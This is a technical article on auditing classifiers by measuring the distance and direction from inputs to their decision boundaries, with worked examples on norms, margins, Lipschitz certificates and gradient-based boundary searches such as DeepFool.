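# Auditing Classifiers by Distance and Direction to Their Decision Boundaries

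## Decision boundaries, distance, sign and direction

A classifier is a function that takes a description of something, such as an image or a loan application, and returns one label from a fixed list. The description is a row of numbers, one for each feature, so every possible input is a point in a space with one dimension per feature. The classifier divides this space into decision regions, one for each label, and the surfaces between the regions are its decision boundaries. A small change, even to a single number, can change an input's label only if the input is close to a boundary. Auditing a classifier by distance and direction means measuring how far chosen inputs are from the nearest boundary, and in which direction it lies, and drawing conclusions about the model from these measurements.

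### Scores and boundaries

Most current classifiers, including neural networks, compute a raw score for each class, called a logit, and predict the class with the highest logit. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. Softmax keeps the classes in the same order, and classes with equal logits get equal probabilities.

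With two classes, the predicted label and probabilities depend only on f(x), the first logit minus the second. The classifier gives the first label where f(x) is positive and the second where it is negative. The boundary is the set of inputs at which f(x) = 0 and both probabilities equal one half. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2020), in *Auditing and Debugging Deep Learning Models via Decision Boundaries*, call any such input a flip point and treat the prediction there as undefined.

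With more than two classes, any pair can tie. *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification* (Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues, 2018) defines the boundary between classes i and j as the set of inputs at which their scores are equal. At some of these inputs a third class outscores both, so the tie does not affect the label. The decision boundary therefore consists only of the inputs at which the top two classes tie. These two classes can each have a probability below one half, as when three classes have probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2.

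### Distance and direction

The boundary distance of an input x is the length of the smallest change δ that brings x + δ onto the boundary. Security researchers study nearly the same quantity under the name "minimal adversarial perturbation", the smallest change to an input that alters the classifier's output. The boundary direction is the unit vector from x towards the nearest boundary point. If two or more boundary points are equally near, x has more than one boundary direction but still a single boundary distance.

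Whether the target is the boundary itself or the far side of it matters a little. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) proposed explaining a decision by the closest situation in which it would have been different, found by searching for a nearby input with a different output. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary object that if a model's scores are continuous, no closest input with a different label exists, because for any point past the boundary there is another closer to the original input. In practice an algorithm can step slightly past the boundary and lose almost nothing, but the definition is cleaner if the target is the boundary, where the two classes' scores are equal.

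Suppose a classifier has the linear score f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5 and the input is (3, 4). The score is 9 + 16 − 5 = 20, which is positive, so the classifier gives the first label. The gradient, which lists the rate at which the score changes with each feature, is (3, 4) everywhere, and its length is √(9 + 16) = 5. A step of length one directly against the gradient lowers the score by 5, the most that any step of that length can. The boundary is therefore 20/5 = 4 away, in the direction (−0.6, −0.8), and the nearest boundary point is (0.6, 0.8), where 1.8 + 3.2 − 5 = 0. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) gives the distance for any linear score with weights w as |f(x)| divided by the length of w. Curved scores have no such formula, so their distances are harder to measure.

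The probability does not determine the distance. Softmax turns the score of 20 into a probability about two billionths below 1. Dividing the whole function by ten gives 0.3x₁ + 0.4x₂ − 0.5, which lowers the score at (3, 4) to 2 and the probability to 0.88. The boundary, the label of every input and the distance of 4 all stay the same.

When a classifier has more than two classes, the distance to the decision boundary is the smallest of the distances to a tie between the predicted class and each rival. No third class can be ahead at the nearest tie, because it would have had to tie with the predicted class at a shorter distance. The nearest rival is not always the class with the second-highest score. Suppose all scores are linear, the predicted class leads class B by 2 and class C by 6, and the gradients of those score differences have lengths 1 and 6. The tie with B is then 2 away and the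 tie with C is 1 away, so an auditor who checked only B would report twice the true distance.

### Two meanings of the sign

A distance has no sign, but it is often useful to give it one. With two classes, the natural choice is the sign of f(x), which shows which side of the boundary the input is on and therefore its predicted label. *DeepFool* uses the sign this way, and computing it requires only the model.

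Other work gives the distance a sign that depends on the true label. Jiang, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions*, count a training example's distance as positive if the example is on the correct side of the boundary and negative otherwise. Elsayed and colleagues also use the true label, but the sign in their training penalty is reversed, so it is negative for a correct prediction.

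Suppose a lender's model gives a negative score to applicants it refuses. A refused applicant who would have defaulted has a negative signed distance under the first convention and a positive one under that of Jiang and colleagues, because the refusal was correct. Nobody knows whether a refused applicant would have repaid, so an auditor often cannot determine the sign under the second convention where it would be useful. The size of the distance does not show whether the decision was correct either. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) points out that proving a label is stable around an input leaves open whether the label is correct, since a model can be confidently wrong throughout the neighbourhood.

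### Every distance presupposes a norm and a scale

The figure of 4 in the example is a Euclidean length. Euclidean length is one of several common norms, which are rules for assigning a length to a change. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) defines the three most relevant here. The ℓ₁ norm is the sum of the absolute changes in all features, the ℓ₂ norm is Euclidean length, and the maximum norm, written ℓ∞, is the largest absolute change in any one feature. *GeCo* (2021), a system for generating counterfactual explanations, combines ℓ₁ and ℓ∞ with a count of the features changed, so that it can limit all three at once.

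For a linear score, changing the norm changes only the denominator of the distance. Elsayed and colleagues state that measuring distance in the p-norm requires measuring the gradient in the q-norm, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. For the maximum norm, the denominator is the sum of the absolute weights, 3 + 4 = 7, so the distance becomes 20/7. For the ℓ₁ norm, the denominator is the largest absolute weight, 4, so the distance becomes 5.

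| How length is measured | Distance from (3, 4) | Nearest boundary point, in the original units |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 4 | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Maximum norm | 20/7, about 2.86 | (1/7, 8/7) |
| ℓ₁ norm | 5 | (3, −1) |
| Euclidean, x₁ in units ten times smaller | about 4.99 | about (2.96, −0.97) |

The last row changes a unit rather than the norm. If x₁ was in centimetres and someone records it in millimetres, the input becomes (30, 4) and the same classifier becomes 0.3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5. The gradient now has length √16.09, about 4.01, so the distance is about 4.99. The direction is about (−0.07, −1.00), so almost all of the change is in x₂, whereas a substantial share was in x₁ before. The prediction for every input stays the same. If the new unit were instead ten times larger than a centimetre, the distance would be 0.66 and almost all of the change would be in x₁.

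The nearest boundary point in that row also has a negative x₂, which is impossible if x₂ is something like a length or an income from wages. Restricting the search to inputs with x₂ at or above zero raises the distance from 4.99 to about 13.9, still in the new units. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary allow for such restrictions, including upper and lower limits or whole-number values. They ask only for "a norm appropriate to the data" and leave the scale factors to practitioners.

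That choice is hard to make well when the features measure different kinds of things. Pixels in an image share a common scale, but features describing people usually don't. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) describes two lenders whose training data lead one to equate a year in a job with $5,000 of annual income and the other with $10,000. Suppose both use the same rule, in which a year in the job raises the score as much as $7,000 of income, and an applicant falls short by the equivalent of two years in the job, or $14,000 of income. Suppose also that both measure change in the ℓ₁ norm, as most work on counterfactual explanations does. On the first lender's scale, two more years have length 2 and $14,000 more income has length 2.8, so the nearest boundary point is two more years in the same job. On the second lender's scale, the two years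 still have length 2 but the income has length 1.4, so the nearest boundary point is a raise, and the applicant gets different advice even though the rule is the same.

*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* suggests that it is better to scale distances by how much money, effort or time a change takes than by the spread of the training data. It also acknowledges that these amounts differ from person to person, so there is still no single correct scale. A boundary distance therefore means little without its norm and units, and a finding that disappears under another reasonable scaling results from the choice of scaling.

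### Three quantities called margin

Much of the relevant literature uses the term "margin" instead of "distance". In *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks*, Mouton (2024) warns that "margin" can refer to three different things.

The output margin is the difference between two class scores, which is 20 in the linear example. It is trivial to compute, even for a very large network, but multiplying all the scores by ten also multiplies the margin by ten without moving the boundary. The input margin is the boundary distance defined above, which is 4 in the example. Elsayed and colleagues call it intractable to compute exactly for deep networks, but consider it often more useful in practice than the output margin because it directly measures how much the input can be disturbed without changing the prediction.

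A deep network transforms its input in stages, called layers, and the numbers that each layer outputs form a space of their own. The hidden margin is the distance to the decision boundary in one of these spaces, with the remaining layers treated as the classifier. Such distances are hard to interpret because the axes have no plain meaning, and hard to compare because their scale is largely arbitrary, like the choice between centimetres and millimetres. Jiang and colleagues point out that in a network built from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through and turn negative ones into zero, one can multiply one layer's weights by a positive constant and divide the next layer's by the same constant. Every prediction stays the same, but distances in the first layer's output space are multiplied by that constant. To correct for this, Jiang and colleagues divide each distance by a measure of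 how widely the layer's values are spread.

Authors also differ over whether "margin" refers to one input or to a whole dataset. Elsayed and colleagues use the word only for the smallest distance over all training points, whereas Mouton uses it for each sample separately.

### Bounds, and what access allows

Exact distances are rarely available for a network, so most methods give a bound. Any boundary point that a search finds gives an upper bound, because the nearest boundary point cannot be further away. In the linear example, suppose an auditor knows only the labels and finds that (3, −2) has a different label from (3, 4). Repeatedly halving the segment between them leads to the boundary at (3, −1), so the distance from (3, 4) to the boundary is at most 5, compared with a true value of 4.

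A lower bound, or certificate, is a radius within which the label provably does not change. Weng and colleagues remark that a lower bound is harder to find than an upper bound, which follows easily from any successful attack. One way to find a lower bound is to prove a limit on how fast the score can change. If f never changes by more than 8 per unit of distance, a score of 20 cannot reach zero within a distance of 20/8 = 2.5. Together with the earlier result, this places the distance to the boundary between 2.5 and 5.

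A small upper bound on the distance to the boundary proves that a decision is fragile, but a large one proves very little, because the search may have missed a closer boundary. Random changes can miss it too, even if a thousand of them leave the label unchanged. Showing that a decision is robust requires a certificate, which gives a lower bound on the distance.

The access a model's owner allows determines which of these quantities an auditor can obtain. With gradient access, the auditor can read the scores and their derivatives, and so knows at each point which direction lowers the score fastest. With score access, the auditor sees scores or probabilities but not derivatives. With label-only access, the auditor submits inputs and sees only the predicted labels. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (2020) describes this as the least that any model open to queries must reveal, and as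 a realistic case because an outsider may see only the actions of a larger system that contains the model.

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, use coarser terms. Black-box access lets an auditor only submit inputs and study outputs, while white-box access also lets the auditor inspect the weights, internal activations and gradients. They argue that black-box access is too weak for a rigorous audit. They also describe an arrangement that would let the auditor run arbitrary computations on the system, including computing gradients, but not copy its parameters. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum an audit should require, partly because its results are faithful to how the system behaves in use.

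A classifier's labels fully determine its decision boundary, so an auditor can estimate distance to the boundary from labels alone. *Smoothing the Black-Box* (2026) does this, but it needs many queries per input. A finite number of labels cannot certify the distance unless the auditor also assumes something about the model, because a small region with a different label could always lie between the points tested. Richer outputs are also not always closer to what the auditor wants to test. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) defines fairness in terms of the classifier's final decisions and treats audits based on fuller outputs as surrogates for testing those decisions.

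### What an auditor might ask

The simplest question is how easily a single decision would change. A refusal deserves a second look if a trivial change in the recorded data would reverse it, regardless of the probability the model assigned.

An auditor may also ask which features a decision depends on. The boundary direction gives one answer, subject to the cautions about scale. Varying one feature while holding the rest fixed gives another. In the linear example, x₂ alone must fall by 5 to reach the boundary, or x₁ alone by 20/3 (about 6.67). These figures are less informative than the joint distance of 4 because they ignore combined changes, but each is in the feature's own units, so the auditor doesn't need to convert between features. The changes can still produce impossible people, for instance when income changes and net worth is held fixed.

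Two groups may have the same approval rate even though the approved members of one are much closer to the boundary, so that small errors in their records would more often lose them approval. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary propose a more direct comparison, which pairs each record with a copy that differs only in gender and checks for changes in distance as well as in label. A gap between the average distances of two groups is weaker evidence than a gap within such pairs, because the groups may also differ in income or employment. However, the paired comparison can miss a model's response to gender through other features, which the copy leaves unchanged.

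## What mathematics says about distance to a boundary

Suppose an auditor had a function d that returned the exact signed distance from any input to the decision boundary of a two-label classifier, positive where the classifier gives the first label and negative where it gives the second. Trained networks don't come with such a function, but its properties provide a standard for judging estimates and show how much an auditor could learn from a single exact value. Lengths are Euclidean unless stated otherwise.

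### Lipschitz constant, gradient and nearest point

The function d is 1-Lipschitz, meaning that if inputs x and y are a distance s apart, d(x) and d(y) differ by at most s. If x and y have the same label, let z be the boundary point nearest to y. The path from x to y to z reaches the boundary, so x is at most s further from the boundary than y is. The same holds with x and y swapped. If x and y have different labels, the segment between them crosses the boundary at some point w. The distance from x to the boundary is at most the length from x to w, and the distance from y is at most the length from w to y. These two lengths add up to s. Since d(x) and d(y) have opposite signs, they differ by the sum of the two distances, which is at most s.

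The answer for one applicant therefore also limits the possible answers for nearby applicants. If an applicant is at distance 4 from the boundary, everyone within distance 1 of that applicant is between 3 and 5 from the boundary.

von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, state the property for any input space in which a path connects every two points. Their proof uses the straight segment, though, and the segment has to stay inside the space. Imagine that the possible inputs form a horseshoe whose tips are 1 apart, with the label changing at the bend. Each tip is 1 away from the nearest possible input with the other label, so the signed distances are 1 and −1, a difference of 2 between points only 1 apart. The property is safe if the input space is convex, meaning that it contains the segment between any two of its points. An audit that counts only realistic combinations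 of features may lose it.

Now take an input x off the boundary that has a single nearest boundary point p, and move from x straight towards p. After a distance t, p is t closer, so the boundary distance has fallen by at least t. By the Lipschitz property it cannot have fallen by more. The distance therefore changes at a rate of exactly one in this direction and at most one in any other, so the gradient has length one and lies along the line through x and p. (The argument assumes that d has a gradient at x. Brau, Rossolini and colleagues (2023), in *Robust-by-Design Classification via Unitary-Gradient Neural Networks*, take this from a 1959 theorem of Federer.)

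The gradient ∇d points away from p on the positive side of the boundary and towards p on the negative side. The formula p = x − d(x)∇d(x) holds on both sides. For the input (3, 4) and the earlier linear score, 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5, it gives (3 − 4 × 0.6, 4 − 4 × 0.8) = (0.6, 0.8), as before.

### The medial axis

Inputs with more than one nearest boundary point form the medial axis. The distance has no gradient at these inputs, because it falls at rate one towards each nearest point, and a gradient of length one allows that rate of decrease in only one direction. Consider a classifier with one feature that gives the first label to values between 20 and 80. The nearest boundary point is 29 below an input of 49 and 29 above an input of 51, while an input of 50 is 30 away from both boundary points. An auditor who compared only the directions at 49 and 51 could conclude that the model treats two nearly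 identical people in opposite ways, even though their distances are the same.

The medial axis has no volume. Béthune, Boissin and colleagues deduce this in *Pay attention to your loss* (2021) from Rademacher's theorem, by which a Lipschitz function has a gradient almost everywhere. An input drawn at random from a continuous distribution therefore has a unique boundary direction with probability one. The medial axis can still come arbitrarily close to every input, as the rational numbers do to every real number. *Distance functions with dense singular sets* (2020) shows that this can happen even though countably many smooth surfaces cover essentially all of the medial axis. It cannot happen for a ReLU network, because the boundary is made of finitely many flat pieces and the medial axis therefore consists of finitely many sheets.

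The direction to the boundary is also unstable close to the medial axis. If the boundary is a circle, the medial axis is its centre. A sideways move of 0.1 turns the direction by about 2 degrees at a distance of 3 from the centre, and by 45 degrees at a distance of 0.1. Ignat (2024), in *A short proof of the C¹,¹ regularity for the eikonal equation*, proves that if a function meets the unit-gradient condition, known as the eikonal equation, throughout a region, its gradient turns at a limited rate. The limit is looser for inputs near the region's edge.

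### The right boundary with the wrong distances

An ordinary score need not have any of these properties. One example is f(x) = ‖x‖² − 1 in two dimensions, where ‖x‖ is the distance of x from the origin. This score is positive outside the unit circle and negative inside, so its boundary is the circle, and an input at radius r is |r − 1| away from it. The gradient of f has length 2r, so the first-order estimate of this distance, the size of the score divided by the length of its gradient, is |r² − 1|/(2r).

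| Radius | Score | First-order estimate | True distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 1.33 | 2 |
| 1.1 | 0.21 | 0.095 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | −0.99 | 4.95 | 0.9 |

Since r² − 1 = (r − 1)(r + 1), the estimate is the true distance multiplied by (r + 1)/(2r). This factor is close to one near the circle, falls towards one half far outside it, and grows without limit towards the centre, where the gradient vanishes. The estimate can therefore be too low or too high, and we can't determine which from the score and gradient at a single input.

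Dividing f by ‖x‖ + 1 gives ‖x‖ − 1, the exact signed distance. The divisor is always positive, so no label changes. More generally, any rescaling that preserves the sign of a score leaves every label unchanged. Von Berg and colleagues conclude that the Lipschitz constant of a score need not reflect the geometry of the decision boundary.

Multiplying the score by a constant leaves the first-order estimate unchanged, because the gradient is multiplied by the same constant, but other rescalings do change it. Cubing the circle score keeps every label the same but cuts the estimate to a third everywhere, even right next to the boundary. At radius 1.1, the estimate becomes 0.032.

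A more common rescaling is to replace logits with probabilities. *FaiR-N* (2020), a method that trains networks with penalties based on boundary distance, writes the first-order estimate in terms of softmax outputs, then replaces it with an approximation that takes less compute. With two classes, the difference between the probabilities is tanh(f/2), so the estimate becomes sinh|f| / ‖∇f‖ instead of |f| / ‖∇f‖. The two estimates agree close to the boundary. For the linear score at (3, 4), the estimate from probabilities is about 49 million, while the estimate from logits is the true distance, 4.

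A model's owner could choose the error in an estimate based on the score f and its gradient. Multiplying f by a positive function g leaves every label unchanged but changes the gradient to g∇f + f∇g. At an input where f is not zero, the owner can make this gradient any vector by choosing a suitable g. The auditor therefore cannot prove anything about the boundary from the score and gradient at one input without knowing more about the score. But the auditor can check the label at the estimated boundary point. If it differs from the label at the input, the distance between the two points is an upper bound on the input's distance to the boundary.

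### When unit gradients are enough

Brau and colleagues prove that if a score is smooth and its gradient has length one on an open region containing its whole boundary, then the score equals the signed distance to the boundary on some open region around it. Their proof follows paths along the gradient and shows that these are the shortest routes to the boundary. Ignat repeats an argument from Caffarelli and Crandall that reaches the same conclusion by more elementary steps.

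If a ball of radius R around an input x lies inside the region where the score f has a gradient of length one, then f is 1-Lipschitz in the ball and cannot exceed f(x) + R there. A short step along the gradient from the highest-scoring point of any smaller ball raises the score at rate one, so the maximum grows at rate one as the ball expands and reaches f(x) + R. Similarly, the minimum is f(x) − R. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring points differ by 2R in score, so they must be at least 2R apart, which is possible only at opposite ends of a diameter. The score rises by 2R over this diameter's length of 2R and never faster than rate one, so it rises at exactly rate one throughout.

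When R = |f(x)|, one end of the diameter has a score of zero, so a boundary point lies at distance |f(x)| from x. No closer point can have a score of zero, because the score changes by at most the distance moved. The distance from x to the boundary is therefore |f(x)|.

The argument also shows that the result holds at x if the ball of radius |f(x)| around x stays inside the region of unit gradient. Suppose a score on a line equals x up to 3, then drops steeply to 0.1 at 3.9, and equals 4 − x from there on. The boundary points are 0 and 4, and the slope has size one around both. At 2.9 the score is 2.9, but the boundary point 4 is only 1.1 away. The result fails here because the steep stretch between 3 and 3.9 lies inside the ball. An auditor who checked the gradient at 2.9, or at a few other points outside this stretch, would not notice the failure.

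### Smooth on the whole space means flat

A smooth score whose gradient has length 1 everywhere must be affine, meaning linear plus a constant, so its boundary is flat. Brau and colleagues cite Sakai (1996), who proves this for twice-differentiable functions on a family of curved spaces in *On Riemannian manifolds admitting a function whose gradient is of constant norm* and describes the case of ordinary space as already known. In *Sharp regularity results for eikonal equations in Banach spaces*, Lê and Tapia-García (2026) assume only that the gradient exists at every point, and give a short proof that they credit to Crandall.

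With the whole space available, the diameter in the previous argument can be as long as one likes. Through any input x there is then an endless straight line along which the score changes at rate one. Let u be the unit vector along this line in the direction of increase, let z be any other input, and let h = z − x. At a distance r from x along the line, the score is f(x) + r one way and f(x) − r the other. Comparing z with these two points through the Lipschitz property gives

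r − ‖ru − h‖ ≤ f(z) − f(x) ≤ ‖ru + h‖ − r.

As r grows, both sides approach u·h, the component of h along the line. For example, if h has length 1 and is perpendicular to the line, the two sides are about ±0.05 at r = 10 and ±0.0005 at r = 1,000. So f(z) = f(x) + u·(z − x) for every z, which means f is affine.

This also has a geometric reason. Lines perpendicular to a curved boundary meet somewhere on one side of it. At or before that meeting place, some points have more than one nearest point on the boundary, and the signed distance has a kink there.

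The result depends on how one measures length. Lê and Tapia-García show that non-affine solutions exist exactly when the surface on which the gradients must lie contains a straight segment. For Euclidean distance this surface is a sphere, which contains none. For maximum-norm distance the gradient must have an ℓ₁ norm of one, and in two dimensions these gradients form a diamond with straight sides. The score f = (x₁ + x₂)/2 + sin(x₁ − x₂)/2, for example, is smooth everywhere, and its two derivatives are never negative and always add up to 1. Raising both features by t raises the score by exactly t, and this change has length t in the maximum norm. The score therefore equals the exact maximum-norm distance to its boundary, although the boundary is wavy.

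### Kinks and what they cost

A score with kinks can still give the exact signed Euclidean distance to a curved or bent boundary. Brau and colleagues give the example ‖x‖ − 1, whose gradient has length one everywhere except at the origin, where it has none. Another example is |x₁| − 1, the exact signed distance to a pair of parallel lines, which has a kink halfway between them. Networks made of ReLU or absolute-value units have such kinks, so the result that only affine scores can be exact does not apply to them. Brau and colleagues therefore require the gradient to have length one almost everywhere when they design networks to approximate signed distances.

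The relaxed condition guarantees less. For example, the score f(x) = min(x₁, x₂) is positive where both features are positive, and its gradient is (1, 0) or (0, 1) except where the two features are equal. At (3, 4) the score is 3, which is the true distance. At (−3, −4) the score is −4, but the nearest boundary point is (0, 0), which is 5 away. The formula x − f(x)∇f(x) gives (−3, 0), which is not on the boundary.

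On the negative side, the size of the score min(x₁, x₂) is the larger of −x₁ and −x₂, which has a valley along the diagonal. It therefore cannot be the distance to the edge, because distance from inside a region to its edge can have ridges, where two edge points are equally near, but never valleys. *Regularity of distance functions from arbitrary closed sets* (2021) shows that this distance is the only "viscosity solution" of the unit-gradient equation that is zero on the edge. A viscosity solution here is a kind of solution that may have ridges but not valleys. *Travelling graphs for the forced mean curvature motion* (2011) shows that, on the whole space, such solutions are exactly the functions formed by taking the lowest of a family of equally steep affine functions, and min(x₁, x₂) is one of the simplest.

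The error is at least a safe one, because the score can only understate the distance to the boundary. A ReLU network whose gradient has length one almost everywhere is 1-Lipschitz, and Brau and colleagues point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that the absolute value of a 1-Lipschitz two-class score never exceeds that distance. The score of 4 at (−3, −4) is therefore a valid certificate, although the largest possible one is 5.

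### A distance-like score for any set of labels

Béthune and colleagues prove that requiring a score to be 1-Lipschitz does not limit the boundaries a classifier can have. If the decision regions of a two-class classifier are closed sets, meaning that they contain their own edges, then some 1-Lipschitz score agrees with the classifier on every input the classifier labels, and this score's gradient has length one almost everywhere. They construct the score as the signed distance to the set of points equally far from the two regions.

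Two closed regions that touch share a point, which would then have both labels. The theorem therefore concerns classifiers that leave a gap between the classes, and the new boundary lies midway between them. If one class occupies the interval from 0 to 1 and the other the interval from 3 to 4, the boundary is at 2. The theorem suits separated data better than a model that labels every input. For a model that does, von Berg and colleagues require only the first label's region to be closed. If an input at distance zero counts as having the first label, the sign of the distance gives every input's label.

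Béthune and colleagues also describe a simpler method, dividing a network's scores by its Lipschitz constant. For inputs within 3 of the origin, the circle score has a Lipschitz constant of 6. Dividing by 6 gives a score of size 1.33 at radius 3, where the true distance is 2; 0.035 at radius 1.1, where it is 0.1; and 0.165 at radius 0.1, where it is 0.9. None of these scores exceeds the true distance, but the last is less than a fifth of it, so a 1-Lipschitz score can be a poor estimate of distance.

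With more than two classes, the definition of a distance-valued classifier can restrict the shape of its decision regions. Brau and colleagues require the difference between each pair of scores to be the signed distance to the set where those two scores are equal. With three classes, the gradients of f₁ − f₂ and f₂ − f₃ add up to the gradient of f₁ − f₃, and all three can have length one, as signed distances require, only if the first two are 120 degrees apart. Where three regions meet at a point in the plane and the scores are smooth, each region must therefore fill an angle of 120 degrees. Béthune and colleagues avoid this restriction by giving the predicted class a score equal to the boundary distance and every other class a score of zero. The difference between the top two scores is then the boundary distance, whatever angles the regions fill.

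None of this shows how to find the distances for an existing model, because the constructions start from the boundary, which the auditor doesn't know.

### What one exact answer proves

Suppose the auditor learns that d is 4 at (3, 4) and that the gradient there is (0.6, 0.8). Every input less than 4 away has the same label as (3, 4), and the point (0.6, 0.8) is on the boundary. The boundary touches the ball of radius 4 around (3, 4) at this point without entering it. If the boundary is smooth there, its tangent plane (in two dimensions, a line) is perpendicular to the gradient, and it cannot bend around (3, 4) more tightly than the ball does. If the nearest boundary point is a corner, as it was for min(x₁, x₂) at (−3, −4), the boundary has no tangent plane there.

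If a classifier is known to be linear, the tangent is the whole boundary, so one answer is enough to recover it. Here the boundary is the line 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂ = 1, or 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 5. One answer is not enough without knowing that the classifier is linear, because the unit circle gives the same answer at (3, 4). That point is 5 from the origin and therefore 4 from the circle, with the same nearest point and gradient as for the line. A second question at (3, −4) separates the two classifiers, because the signed distance there is −2.4 for the line and 4 for the circle.

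### Following a line to its first crossing

Exact distances also let an auditor search along a chosen line, such as the one from a refused applicant towards higher income. The ball of radius |d| around the current point contains no boundary, so a step of length |d| along the line cannot jump over a boundary. The auditor takes the step, gets the distance at the new point and repeats. Computer graphics programs use this procedure, called sphere tracing, to find where a ray of light first meets a surface.

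Suppose the boundary is the unit circle and the auditor starts at (−3, 0.6) and moves right, keeping x₂ fixed. The first crossing is at x₁ = −0.8. Each step is as long as the current distance to the boundary, which is 2.059 at the start, so the first four steps lead to x₁ = −0.941, −0.825, −0.805 and −0.801. Close to the crossing, each step removes about 80% of the remaining gap. In general, the share removed is the cosine of the angle between the line of travel and the perpendicular to the boundary. The auditor therefore reaches the boundary fastest along a line that meets it head-on, and may need a great many steps along one that only grazes it.

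The search can miss the boundary if the distances are too high. If the auditor used the circle score ‖x‖² − 1 as the step length, the first step would be 8.36 long and would land at x₁ = 5.36, on the far side of the circle. The label there is the same as at the start, so the auditor would find no crossing. Distances that are too low only add steps, so the absolute value of a 1-Lipschitz score also works as a step length.

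The balls along the way prove that the label stays constant up to the crossing. By stepping just past it and continuing from the other side, the auditor can record every change of label between two inputs, down to a small tolerance. The tolerance is necessary because the steps shrink towards zero without reaching the boundary. The auditor can miss a region thinner than this tolerance, and a line that just touches the boundary can be hard to distinguish from one that crosses it.

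### How little of the space one answer covers

Every point in a ball with a single label is classified the same way, but in many dimensions the ball fills only a small part of the input space. If every feature runs from 0 to 1 and the input at the centre is 0.5 from the boundary, the ball fills π/4, or 79%, of the unit square with two features and 52% of the cube with three. In n dimensions its volume is πⁿᐟ² × 0.5ⁿ / Γ(n/2 + 1), where Γ extends the factorial to fractions. For ten features this is π⁵/(120 × 1,024), or about 0.25% of the cube, and for a hundred it is about 2 × 10⁻⁷⁰.

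The rest of the volume is towards the corners. The distance from the centre to a corner is 0.71 in the square, 1.58 in the ten-dimensional cube, and 5 in a hundred dimensions, which is ten times the radius of the ball. Further answers add more balls, but covering the ten-dimensional cube requires at least 402 of this size, and the true number is higher because balls cannot fill a space without overlapping.

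The calculation counts every point of the cube equally. Real applicants or photographs may be concentrated in a small part of it, so a ball around one of them could contain a much larger share of the real inputs than of the cube's volume. To estimate that share, an auditor needs data on where real inputs lie as well as the distance to the boundary.

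## Finding the nearest boundary point with gradients

Even with gradient access, an auditor has to search for the nearest boundary point to find the distance to the boundary. This search is a non-convex optimisation problem, so it can end at a boundary point that is closer than its neighbours but not the closest of all. The methods below all use the gradient to guide the search. They differ mainly in how often they recompute it after leaving the input, and therefore in how much computation they need.

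They differ in a small example with two features, x and y, and the score f = x²/4 + y² − 1. The boundary is an ellipse that crosses the x-axis at ±2 and the y-axis at ±1. The input (1, 0) is inside the ellipse and has a score of −0.75. On the boundary y² = 1 − x²/4, so the squared distance from (1, 0) to a boundary point is 3x²/4 − 2x + 2, which is smallest at x = 4/3. The nearest boundary points are (4/3, 0.745) and (4/3, −0.745). Both are 0.816 from the input, in directions 66 degrees off the x-axis.

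### One gradient, with and without a line search

The first-order estimate takes one forward pass through the network to compute the scores and one backward pass per rival class to compute a gradient. At (1, 0) the gradient is (0.5, 0), so the estimate is 0.75/0.5 = 1.5, nearly twice the true distance. For the circle in the previous section, the estimate was too low at radius 3 and too high near the centre. The estimate doesn't come with a boundary point, so it is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the distance.

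A line search keeps the direction of the gradient and ignores the estimated length. From (1, 0) it moves along the x-axis until the label changes at (2, 0), which gives a distance of 1.0. This is an upper bound on the distance to the nearest boundary point, because (2, 0) is on the boundary. Brau, Rossolini and colleagues (2023), in *On the Minimal Adversarial Perturbation for Deep Neural Networks*, needed about 17 forward passes and a single gradient per rival class for such a search. Repeated halving can land on a later crossing and miss the first, so they begin by halving the whole interval several times and keep the shortest interval that still ends in the other label. They also tried Newton's method, which took three or four evaluations but isn't guaranteed to find the first crossing.

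The line search still overestimates the distance by 22% here, because it searches only along the x-axis. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) shows that, for a flat boundary, the distance along a line is the true distance divided by the cosine of the angle between the line and the direction to the nearest boundary point. At an angle of 66 degrees, that distance would be 2.0. The ellipse curves towards the x-axis, which reduces the distance to 1.0.

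The input (1, 0.1) has only one nearest boundary point, at a distance of 0.72, but the first-order estimate is 1.37 and the line search gives 0.87. The errors at (1, 0) are therefore not caused by its having two nearest boundary points, which places it on the medial axis.

### Linearising a probability

As the previous section showed, a first-order estimate based on probabilities can greatly overestimate the distance to the boundary, even when the boundary is flat. Suppose the logit difference is x₁ and the input has x₁ = 5, so the boundary is 5 away. The two probabilities differ by 0.9866, and this difference changes by only 0.0133 per unit of x₁, so the estimated distance is 0.9866/0.0133 ≈ 74.

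With two classes, the gradients of the probability difference and the logit difference point in the same direction, so a line search gives 5 in either case. A method that relies on the estimated length cannot correct a poor estimate as easily. *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (Mickisch, Assion and colleagues, 2020) describes its distance measurements as linearising class probabilities with DeepFool. In this example, DeepFool's first step would then land 69 units past the boundary. Because the label has changed there, the method would stop and report 74, which is a valid upper bound but almost 15 times the true distance.

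### Searches that consult the gradient again

DeepFool repeats the first-order step until the label changes. Each step linearises the score difference between the original label and every rival, then moves to the nearest of the resulting flat boundaries. On the unit circle, starting from radius 3, the successive radii are 1.67, 1.13 and 1.01. The first step alone underestimates the distance by a third, and the later steps correct this. The steps approach the circle from one side, so the last one needs a small extension to change the label. On the ellipse, the first step goes from (1, 0) to (2.5, 0), which is already outside, so DeepFool stops with a distance of 1.5. A line search back towards the input would reduce this to 1.0.

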